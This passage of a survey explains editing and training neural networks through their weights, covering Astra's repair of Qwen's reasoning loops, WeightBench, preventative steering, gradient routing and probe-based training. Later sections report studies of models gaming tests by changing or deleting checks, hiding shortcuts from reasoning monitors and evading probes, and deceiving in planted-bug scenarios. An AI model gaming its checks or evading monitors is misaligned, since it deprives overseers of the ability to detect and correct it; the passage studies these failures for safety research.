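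Astra could inspect and change Qwen's weights in Python and test the model on practice problems up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to a direction that the neurons in layers 15 and 19 were adding to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from the outgoing weights of 64 neurons in each layer. Each neuron has 1,024 outgoing weights, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours.

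| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. The share of mathematics answers that Qwen finished rose by 60 percentage points and the share it got right rose by 40, so the extra finished answers are more than enough to account for the improvement. The edit removed an obstacle to skills the model already had, and nothing in these figures suggests that Qwen learned any mathematics.

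A comparison with Google's Gemma 3 270M supports this. Gemma is also poor at mathematics but rarely loops, and the same procedure raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. A Russian account of the work, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), explains that Gemma's errors were ordinary arithmetic and algebra mistakes with no single local cause to repair. Kundu's attempt with Claude also failed and lowered the score by 0.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma has only a third as many weights as Qwen and may have had less hidden skill to release.

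Astra also needed to see a network running to recognise some faults. Takehi and colleagues gave it pairs of Gemma models, one of which had learned to be sycophantic. Astra failed to pick out the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all four attempts, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could write prompts and see where each model's attention went. This limit may not be fundamental, because Claude picked the right model from weights alone in all six of Kundu's runs. However, Kundu used different pairs and also gave Claude the models' vocabulary and the weights that represent each word, which make it easier to connect changes inside a model with words.

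### One fault, several repairs

Later searches led to edits in other parts of Qwen, which suggests that Astra had not originally found a single broken part. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran three separate searches with Astra on Qwen's mathematics, and all three ended with edits to layer 23, which the original edit had not touched. In Kundu's replication, Claude changed how the model turns its final activations into word scores.

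| Study and editor | What the edit changed | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues, Astra | 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19 | 7.9%, then 48.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, Astra | One neuron in layer 23 | 8.4%, then 37.8% |
| Kundu, Claude | The final scores for all words, and for two tokens in particular | 6.7%, then 58.1% |

The one-neuron edit is simple enough to follow in detail. Astra took the output weights for five words that often signal doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps") and averaged them. It subtracted the average for eight words that often signal progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". After adjusting for the model's final rescaling and setting the length to 1, it had a direction *u* that should point towards doubt. It then subtracted *u* from the outgoing weights of neuron 507. If W is the layer's outgoing weights and *a* is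 its list of neuron activations, the new output is:

W′a = Wa − a₅₀₇u

In the toy model of the kettle sentence, the neuron had outgoing weights of (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the heat direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.1, −0.3). With the neuron's activation at 1, the final stream becomes (1.4, 0.2), and the probability of "hot" falls from 62 to 40 per cent. The edit works like steering with a strength proportional to the neuron's activation, so it has no effect in a sentence where the activation is zero.

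Hu and colleagues published a log of Astra's whole search for this edit. On the first test, Qwen answered 19 of 128 problems correctly and hit the length limit on 111. Astra then tried weakening or removing several attention heads and groups of neurons, with small gains at best. Redirecting neuron 40 of layer 23 cut the score on a fixed set of 48 problems from 6 to 1, while the edit to neuron 507 raised it to 20.

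Astra also ran controls on the same 48 problems. Reversing the direction at half strength gave no right answers, and subtracting a random direction of the same length gave 10 right answers. Both results suggest that the doubt direction mattered, although a single random direction is a weak comparison. Switching off neuron 507 gave 4 right answers, slightly fewer than the original model, so the neuron was probably not causing the loops. The edit used it to counteract doubt. Hase and colleagues found something similar for facts, where edits worked at almost any layer, whether or not tracing had identified that layer.

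The edit raised the number of right answers from 126 to 484 on 1,152 practice questions that Astra had not used to choose it. It corrected 377 wrong answers and made 19 right answers wrong. Both versions of the model scored zero on 64 problems from a harder competition, which again suggests that the edit could only bring out skills Qwen already had.

Claude's repair was cruder in one respect. It rescaled the final scores, which flattens the model's probabilities. For example, halving the kettle scores of 2 and 1.5 lowers the probability of "hot" from 62 to 56 per cent. This gives a model that has become nearly certain to repeat itself a better chance of writing something else. Anyone running a model can get the same effect by raising its temperature, a standard setting for how random its choices are. When Kundu tested this change alone, it raised the mathematics score only to between 20.9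 and 22.1 per cent but accounted for nearly all of the gain in following instructions. The rest of the edit changed the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Hu and colleagues had forbidden global changes like the rescaling because they wanted repairs to specific parts.

### How often the searches succeed

The three searches on Qwen's mathematics improved its MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points, with edits that changed 1,023, about a million and nearly two million stored numbers respectively. Larger edits did not consistently produce larger gains. Some of the difference in gains may come from the instructions given to Astra. In the weakest search, the researchers initially asked it to concentrate on loops, and broadened the request only when it had used 46 of its 50 tests.

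Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches on seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen. In six of them, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any edit helped. This was usually the right decision. On the larger model, with 9 billion weights, a mathematics edit raised the score on a practice set by 29.69 points but lowered the score on the real test from 97.70 to 97.35 per cent. A search that tries many edits on small sets of questions will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance.

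The successful edits to the larger model raised scores slightly, by 1.85 points for following instructions, 3.03 for scientific problems and 1.54 for scientific programming, where the gain was one more solved problem out of 65. The instruction-following edit also cut unfinished answers on practice questions from 58 to 2, while right answers rose by 32, so finishing more answers could explain that gain as well.

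An edit aimed at one subject often helped with another. The small model's mathematics edit raised its score on scientific problems by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from the search that targeted those problems directly. This would make sense if the model's main problem in both subjects was failing to finish its answers. But getting a model to finish more answers doesn't always increase the number it gets right. One edit for medical questions cut unfinished practice answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but correct answers also fell, from 1,376 to 1,356.

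### What the weights show and what the reader remembers

Naming a game from a network's weights may take less understanding than it seems to. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* plotted the size of the weights leaving each input square. Breakout's paddle showed up along the bottom row and Pac-Man's maze was visible, so a person could identify the games too. Shuffling the weights erased the pictures. To rule out the possibility that Astra remembered particular networks, the researchers trained new ones on Whac-A-Mole and on two game variants they had designed. They concluded that Astra does read the layout, mostly from the input layer.

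Kundu removed this clue by training networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial arrangement. Claude still named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts, though published lists of which byte holds which object's position may have helped. Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when Kundu asked what data a network had learned from, Claude tended to give the most common answer. It chose "English" for the small language models in all 15 runs, although one had learned Python and another Japanese in Latin letters.

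Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, designed a test to distinguish reading weights from relying on memory. Ahmed trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs in ten classes, and gave Claude its roughly 125,000 weights as text with no tools. Claude identified the collection from the output weights with 90 per cent confidence. These weights separated classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six, which matches how CIFAR-10 numbers its vehicle and animal classes.

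Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as well as before. Claude found the new grouping, but still matched the outputs to the standard list and described cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. If it had followed the weights from the image to each output, the numbering would not have mattered.

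The renumbering test was a single run, but other errors suggest the same conclusion. Given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, Claude described its inputs as photographs of animals. It correctly identified a feature for dark green that favoured one output, but labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees".

Claude was much better at arithmetic on individual layers. For instance, it worked out that Ahmed had stopped one network after about three training steps. These networks keep a running estimate of how much each signal varies, which starts at 1 and retains 90 per cent of its old value at each step. If the signal varies little, the estimate after three steps is close to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and many of the stored estimates were near that figure.

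Tracing a signal through 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader, so Ahmed's results apply only to reading without tools. Training can extend what a language model can do. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights to take a tiny transformer's weights as text and predict its output. At one stage the model's accuracy stuck at 45 per cent. Diagnosis showed that a shortcut ignoring the transformer's neuron layer would score about the same, 45.1 per cent. The model had all the weights to read, so the difficulty lay in combining many steps of calculation. Ahmed reports that accuracy eventually reached up to 99 per cent, with staged training and with ordinary code doing the steps that involve no weights. The transformers had only one layer, though, and kept only eight numbers at each position.

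Future tests could use better controls than shuffling all the weights, the method used in earlier studies. Shuffling destroys every pattern a reader could use, so it shows little about which pattern the reader relied on. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) proposes changing only which hidden neuron feeds which set of outgoing weights. The final layer keeps the same numbers and many of the same overall statistics, but the network computes something else. A reader that describes both versions the same way can't be relying on what the network does. Researchers have to check that the swap changes the network's outputs, because exchanging two unused or identical neurons has no effect.

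### Patching without practice runs

In the Qwen experiments, Astra could try an edit, see the score and try again. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, wanted to measure what language models can do when they have little or no such feedback. Their benchmark has 42 tasks, on networks from 2,000 weights to 7 billion. Each task limits how often the editor may run the network, and software watches for attempts to run it secretly or train it. The score for an edit is:

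score = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

Here G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, D is the drop on tests of other abilities, and u and c are the shares of the editing and testing budgets used. An edit that achieves half the possible improvement but lowers other scores by 10 percentage points gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, before the two small budget penalties.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
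|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Both editors scored highest at reading networks and writing new ones. GPT-6.1-sol's repair score leaves out four tasks on reasoning loops because Marasini and colleagues did not test it on them. Opus scored above zero on three of those four, but no editor repaired a language model nearly as well as gradient descent could. For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution uses help that the editors don't get, such as gradients, so some of these repairs may be impossible to find from the weights alone.

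Some editors also scored lower for reasons unrelated to skill. Any run that the monitoring software flags scores zero until a person reviews it. The software flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs, and nobody had reviewed them yet.

The most interesting failure involves impossible edits. Some tasks ask for knowledge that the network never had, and the right response is to refuse. Others look similar but only require removing an obstacle, as with Qwen's loops. All three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 at telling the two apart, about the same as guessing. Language models can therefore remove an obstacle without being able to tell beforehand that one is the problem.

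### Understanding or guided search

The results so far could mean that the editor understands the weights well enough to see what needs changing, or that it tries plausible edits and keeps whatever improves the score. Trial and error can't explain the results for the game-playing networks, because Astra repaired the car and wrote several networks without any feedback. But those results show knowledge of the task more than understanding of a trained network. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

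Language models seem to rely heavily on feedback when they edit weights. Astra's log contains many failed edits, the three mathematics searches ended in different places, and editors do badly on WeightBench's repairs. Even so, random search would have been a poor substitute. *Self-WSP* (2026) let a language model edit its own weights and compared the results with the same number of random edits. Random search did as well on GSM8K, but on the harder MATH-500 it found no improvement, while the model's own edits reached 17.3 per cent. Random search needed about 70 per cent more attempts to find an edit that scored 13.6 per cent, which set 256 rows of one layer to zero.

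The large gain on GSM8K is weak evidence that the editor understood the loop, because almost any disturbance can break it. The MATH-500 result, together with Hu and colleagues' test of the reversed direction, suggests that understanding helps to narrow the search. The language model seems to make informed guesses, which are then kept or discarded based on results on the practice problems.

A designer who can train Qwen does not need Astra to stop its loops, because ordinary training can find similar repairs. In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), gradient descent found tiny edits that stop the loops. The core of one edit changed the outgoing weights of only four neurons and had nearly the same effect on every text, so it amounted to a steering vector stored in the weights. The paper also describes an existing training method that penalises the first token of each loop, which reduced looping in a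 larger Qwen model from 22.9 to 1 per cent.

Skianis and Likas compared the approaches more systematically, with four language models as editors and six tasks. People usually teach a model such a task without training by putting worked examples in its prompt. The edited models recovered most of the accuracy that those examples provide, without having them in the prompt. When an editor finished, the edited model was about as accurate as one fine-tuned on the same examples, and the editor had changed 100 to 100,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning does. Some runs never finished, and one editor did worse than fine-tuning when those runs were counted.

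A large gain in an editing score can come from tuning or a lenient measure, with no contribution from a language model. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) compared conventional editors with language models that had the same resources and wrote programs to edit an image generator, for example so that requests for a cat produced a green cat. Extending and tuning a conventional editor by hand raised an automatic score for how well the image matched the words by 26.0 points, with no detectable change in how often the edit met all its criteria. In a comparison between two conventional editors, a 21.4-point advantage disappeared once the researchers also required the right subject to be in the picture.

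### Faster progress, and better audits

Hindustan Times reports that some observers worry about a future model improving its own weights, then using its new abilities to improve them again. The current evidence for this is weak. The networks that Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and the gains in Hu and colleagues' experiments mostly shrank as the edited model got better. Edits that only remove obstacles will also stop helping once the obstacles are gone. The Self-WSP result shows that a model can make useful changes to itself, but the gains were on problems where it started from a very low score.

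The low cost of this work is a better reason for concern. Kundu's whole replication used $83.38 of access to Claude, so many people could afford to look for repairs that the original developers had missed. *WeightCode* (2026) describes a way to reuse such repairs by keeping the program that built an edit as well as the edited weights. Two separately trained networks may carry out the same function with different neurons, so copying the changed numbers from one to the other might do nothing useful. Running the program again measures the second network and computes a new edit for it, without another session with a language model. If this works widely, one discovery could improve many models.

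The same ability could help designers catch misbehaviour before they release a model, as other observers quoted by Hindustan Times hope. Barez said that if people ever comprehensively understood the most advanced models, "It'll be the happiest day of my life." For now, the failure on WeightBench's impossible edits is a serious problem for this use. An auditor checking whether a model can help with a dangerous task has to tell whether the model lacks the skill or has it but is blocked from using it, since someone else might remove the block.

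## Using knowledge of the internals to guide training

Steering and weight edits change a network after training, when a concept may already be entangled with many others. Designers who run the training can intervene earlier. Besides choosing the data and the training signal, they can change activations or gradients while the weights are still adjusting. Gradient descent still sets the weights, but designers influence what the network needs to learn and where in the network it is stored.

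### Adding a trait so that the weights need not learn it

Training a model on one thing often also teaches it something else. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught the open model Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events that happened after its training data ended. The model learned the facts, but it also became more likely to make things up on other subjects. They had expected this, because stating a new fact and making one up both require the model to say something it has no grounds for.

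Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering, along with persona vectors, in 2025. It is meant to stop such traits from developing. The designer adds a multiple of the trait's vector to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends.

The kettle example shows why pushing a model towards a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it. When the toy model trained on a text whose next word was "hot", the derivative for the first of the "hot" weights was −0.76. If the designer adds 3v, three times the heat direction, during that step, the model gives "hot" a probability of 96 per cent, which leaves little error to correct. The derivative shrinks to (0.96 − 1) × 3.8, or about −0.15, and the weight moves a fifth as far. Once the designer removes the direction, the weight change raises the probability of "hot" from 62 to 63 per cent, compared with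 66 per cent after ordinary training.

Before training, Qwen answered about 6 per cent of the questions about new facts correctly, since some were guessable. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93 per cent. Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level by steering the finished model, but this cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent. Preventative steering achieved the same reduction while keeping accuracy at 79 per cent, without lowering the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

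The data were the same with and without steering, so the steering caused the difference. But it may do more than spare the weights from learning the trait. Chen and Arditi also fine-tuned Qwen on answers it had written itself, which gave it almost nothing new to learn. With preventative steering, its scores for hallucination and sycophancy still fell from their normal levels to about zero. The weights had probably adjusted to cancel the added direction, so removing that direction left the model pushed the opposite way. Using the method as a precaution on harmless data will therefore probably change the model.

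Some of the changes affect safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that displayed hallucination or sycophancy. At the highest steering strength, all three still scored at least 70 per cent for hallucination, but they responded very differently to harmful requests. Compliance with such requests on the HarmBench test fell from 61 to 22 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91 to 6 per cent for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Training on the hallucination data had made the models less likely to refuse, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage.

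Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and some were unwelcome. Compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent for Llama, and on another safety test the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 per cent. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a designer who checked only those would have missed the good and bad effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and steered a single layer. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may be why they suppressed hallucination more fully.

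### Removing a concept while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training, so the model has to learn the task without it. For a single direction v of length 1, the calculation is:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the toy model this turns the kettle activation (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). The method makes the same subtraction from the error signal g that travels back to earlier layers:

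g′ = g − (g·v)v

Earlier layers then receive no signal to write more or less of the concept. In practice, the designer removes several directions at once during training and stops afterward.

With the heat concept removed, the toy model gives "hot" a probability of only 21 per cent. Its error is larger, so training pushes it harder to predict the word in some other way. It might learn that "hot" often follows "boiled". Removing a concept is useful if it was a bad reason for a right answer, but less useful if the training examples show the unwanted behaviour, because the model can still lower its error by learning that behaviour through directions the designer did not remove.

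In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on data that showed a desired and an undesired trait together. For example, a model trained on French answers recommending extreme sports was supposed to learn to answer in French without picking up emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. Across nine such datasets, concept ablation was on average worse than the best methods at balancing keeping the desired trait with suppressing the undesired one. Preventative steering was among the better existing methods.

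The researchers' own method, the inoculation adapter, puts the undesired trait in a separate set of weights. They train these weights on the trait alone, attach them and keep them fixed while the model learns its task, and then discard them. In one test, every training answer was in enciphered French. With the adapter attached during training, the model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though that training included no ordinary French.

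The averages are too uncertain to show which method is best. The comparison also measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether concept ablation removed the directions through which a model would have learned each trait. Removing random directions in the same way would be a useful control.

### Confining what a model learns to chosen neurons

Gradient routing leaves the activations alone and controls which parts of the network learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, attach a multiplier α to the connections that carry error signals backwards, and choose its value separately for each training example. If a unit v feeds into later units u, then:

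routed derivative at v = sum over u of α(v→u) × (routed derivative at u) × ∂u/∂v

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary back-propagation, and setting one to 0 blocks learning through that connection without changing the network's output for the example. When the training text concerns viruses, a designer could block learning through every route except the one through a few spare neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

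The clearest demonstration used a small image network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. Cloud and colleagues routed digits 0–4 to the first half of those numbers and digits 5–9 to the second half. They trained a separate network to redraw every digit from the second half alone. It could draw 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same blur each time, so the second half held almost no information about those digits.

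Language doesn't divide into such clear categories, but the routed region can also learn related words that were not labelled. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues let the error signals for the word "California" pass through only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that entry also lined up with the output weights for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words. They could make the model write about California by adding a single number to the entry.

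Once some neurons have learned to handle the routed examples, they also help with similar examples that nobody labelled, an effect called absorption. The error on those examples is then small, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing. This matters because labels for dangerous material are never complete. In a test with children's stories, the aim was a model that could not predict stories about forests. When some forest stories had no label, deleting the routed neurons removed more of this ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed text.

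Their experiment on virology shows that the deletion can also damage unrelated abilities. They routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology text linked to weapons (by 1.69). A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the biology documents, as someone might to recover the knowledge. Its error on biology stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement hardly changed the gap, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

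Later versions separate knowledge much more cleanly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-weight model a removable group of neurons for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as training a new model without that subject, and performance on general text stayed close to normal. The removal also held up well when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the missing subject. A conventional unlearning method failed this test, as did the methods Deeb and Roger tried. The results held in models of up to 5 billion weights, although larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

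A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. It trains the main model on filtered data and then adds each subject back with LoRA, the small set of added weights. But gradient routing beat both LoRA and filtering when half of the data had no labels. Roland and colleagues note that this agrees with the 2024 experiments and with *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production models.

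A designer has to decide before training begins which ability to isolate, but can then easily test the internal change by deleting the neurons and checking whether the ability is gone.

### Training the answer to a question that nobody asks

Swaps with the Jacobian lens suggest that a model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words. If so, teaching a model what it would say about a situation should change how it handles that situation, even when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

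1. Take 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model start each one, and stop it at a random point.
2. Add a question that asks the model to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Show the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document on how its models should behave, and have it write a reflection that applies them to the task.
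4. Take the principles out of the prompt and train the model to write the same reflection without them.

The error in the last step covers only the reflection, so training never corrects what the model did in the task itself.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one, and then had to report on its progress. Another 100 scenarios gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks to bring in higher fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (actively deceptive). Reflection training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on the planted bugs and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the hidden instructions.

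After training, the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" far more often before the model had written anything. To find out whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers selected the words about ethics and reflection from those that had increased most. They removed the matching directions from the activations (176 for the planted bugs and 63 for the hidden instructions) and ran the tests again.

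| Dishonesty score | Original model, before and after removal | Reflection-trained model, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25, then 0.25 | 0.07, then 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38, then 0.48 | 0.05, then 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, removing the concepts eliminated nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so the training seems to have worked through those concepts. The result is weaker for hidden instructions, where removal made both models more deceptive and the trained model kept 0.25 of its original 0.33 lead. Most of that improvement must come from concepts outside the list or from changes the lens can't detect.

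Nanda's objection to the blackmail test also applies here. Removing the direction for "honest" makes a model less likely to write the word, so it could suppress the wording of a confession as well as the idea of confessing. The original model's unchanged score doesn't rule this out, because that model confessed less often to begin with.

### When a model learns to evade the readout

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to check the result of training, but not in the training itself. If they had trained Haiku until the lens showed "honest", the word would have been poor evidence of honesty, because training can change a readout without changing the model's behaviour.

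In the second kettle network, the choice of word does not depend on the heat direction. The network has a heat reading of 2 and gives "hot" a probability of 73 per cent. Suppose a designer penalises high readings in the hope that the model will talk less about heat. Training can remove the penalty by subtracting 3v from the activation, which lowers the reading to −1. The probability of "hot" stays at 73 per cent.

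*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case concerns text, not activations, and hiding a concept from a probe might be harder for a model than leaving out a sentence.

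Experiments that use activations to guide training have had mixed results. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, review two other experiments from the same year. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector could lead models either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the set-up. Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that some other probe designs remained effective. One of these scores a whole text by its highest reading, so a model cannot evade it just by lowering the average.

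*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a different remedy, which is to keep updating the probe. A probe gives each activation a score z(h), which is positive if the text seems harmful. Training lowers this loss:

L = average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × (drift from the original model on ordinary prompts)

The first term reaches zero when every score is −1 or below. The researchers used the loss on two models that readily answered harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B modified to stop refusing.

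With a fixed probe, the first term fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, with harmfulness scores that stayed above 0.40 out of 1. When the researchers refitted the probe to the model's current activations after each step, harmful answers became much less common. The same approach raised Qwen3 14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several per layer. The model's general abilities held steady.

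Probes could also still detect harmfulness and dishonesty from the models' internals after training. The researchers trained new probes on the finished models and measured how well the probes separated the two kinds of text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For harmfulness, the new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Wehner and Fritz had found similar results for toxicity.

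This is good evidence that training against a probe doesn't necessarily erase the concept. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch a model hiding its own intentions, because the researchers tested the new probes on labelled answers they had supplied. A model could clearly represent the harm in someone else's text and still disguise its own plans.

The scores also don't capture how strangely the models behaved after training. They explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. Asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from the second model, were broken text. Training with a probe can penalise activations that look harmful, but it doesn't show the model what a good answer would be. The honesty training did not have this problem, and Qwen's answers stayed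 coherent and challenged false claims directly.

### Using a monitor without rewarding evasion

Gradient routing is a way to use an unreliable monitor without rewarding the model for evading it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3 8B, using number puzzles in which the model returns its solution and the code that tests it. The model earns full reward if its solution passes its own test, so it can cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected only the crudest cheat, a test that any solution would pass.

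When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheats that the monitor caught, the model stopped using them. Instead, in about 26 per cent of attempts, it deleted the rule against using a number twice. The monitor missed this cheat, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

The routed version had two extra groups of neurons in every layer. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged changed only the first group, while training on all other attempts changed both. The model was also trained on ordinary programming problems with the first group switched off, so that the second could work alone. The monitor never affected the reward, so evading it brought no advantage. Because the crude cheat still earned the full reward, training put little pressure on the model to find a subtler one.

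By the end of training, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Deleting the group of neurons that had learned from flagged attempts cut this to nearly zero, including the kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more than the original. A control with the same extra neurons and the same deletion, but no routing, still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so routing caused most of the effect. Preventative steering on the same puzzles reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and left the model worse at solving them than the routed one.

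Useful skills can end up in the neurons that the designer deletes. In other experiments by Ward and colleagues, a routed model often did worse at its task than one trained with a penalty. The method can also fail if the undetected cheats have too little in common with the detected ones for the same neurons to learn both. The monitors in these experiments followed simple rules, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which penalties backfire, so it is unclear how often a designer would need the method in ordinary training.

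## Designing networks to be readable from the start

Gradient routing lets a designer reserve part of a network for one ability, but a designer can fix much more before training. The extreme case is Tracr, software that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2023. It compiles a short program, written in a special-purpose language, directly into the weights of a transformer. The designer knows what every part of the network does, so researchers can use these networks to check whether an interpretability tool gives the right answer. But someone has to write the program first, and nobody can write one that holds a conversation. More practical designs fix some of the structure and leave the rest to be learned in training.

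### Named concepts between the input and the answer

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One part of the network turns the input into a list of strengths for concepts that people have named, and a second part computes the answer from that list alone. If φ(x) stands for the features an ordinary network extracts from an input x, the two steps are:

c = W₁φ(x)

scores = W₂c

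Training lowers the error in the concepts as well as the error in the answer, so the training examples need concept labels.

Suppose a model has to tell ducks from hawks using two concepts, "webbed feet" and "hooked beak". For a picture of a duck, it gives them strengths of 0.2 and 0.6. "Duck" has the weights (2, −1) and scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2. "Hawk" has the weights (−1, 1) and scores −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the model answers "hawk". Someone who knows about ducks but not about the network can see the webbed feet and change 0.2 to 1. "Duck" then scores 1.4 and "hawk" −0.4, so the model answers "duck".

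Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections on thousands of pictures in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. They built their bottleneck on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. A language model proposed the concepts, and an object detector labelled which ones appeared in each picture. At test time, they raised the strength of every concept labelled as present. As a control, they shuffled the labels so that they raised the same number of concepts, but the concepts no longer matched the picture.

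| Test | Accuracy before | After correcting concepts | After shuffled corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs of many kinds of object | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| CUB, bird species | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

In the control, raising the wrong concepts helped on neither test and did great damage on the birds, which shows that the names matter. Side effects were modest on ImageNet, where the corrections fixed 41 per cent of the wrong answers and changed 2.7 per cent of the right ones. On the birds, they fixed 61 per cent of the wrong answers and changed 9.9 per cent of the right ones. Larger corrections did more harm.

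These figures may overstate what a person could achieve. For the training pictures, the detector looked only for concepts listed for the picture's true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, each correction also contained a strong hint about the answer, and shuffling would have removed that hint along with the meaning of the names.

A correction of this kind lasts for one picture, and the model may miss webbed feet again in the next. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a way to make it permanent without retraining. If an expert finds wrong concept labels in the training data, their method estimates the weights that training on the right labels would have produced:

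new weights ≈ old weights − H⁻¹(gradient with the right labels − gradient with the wrong ones)

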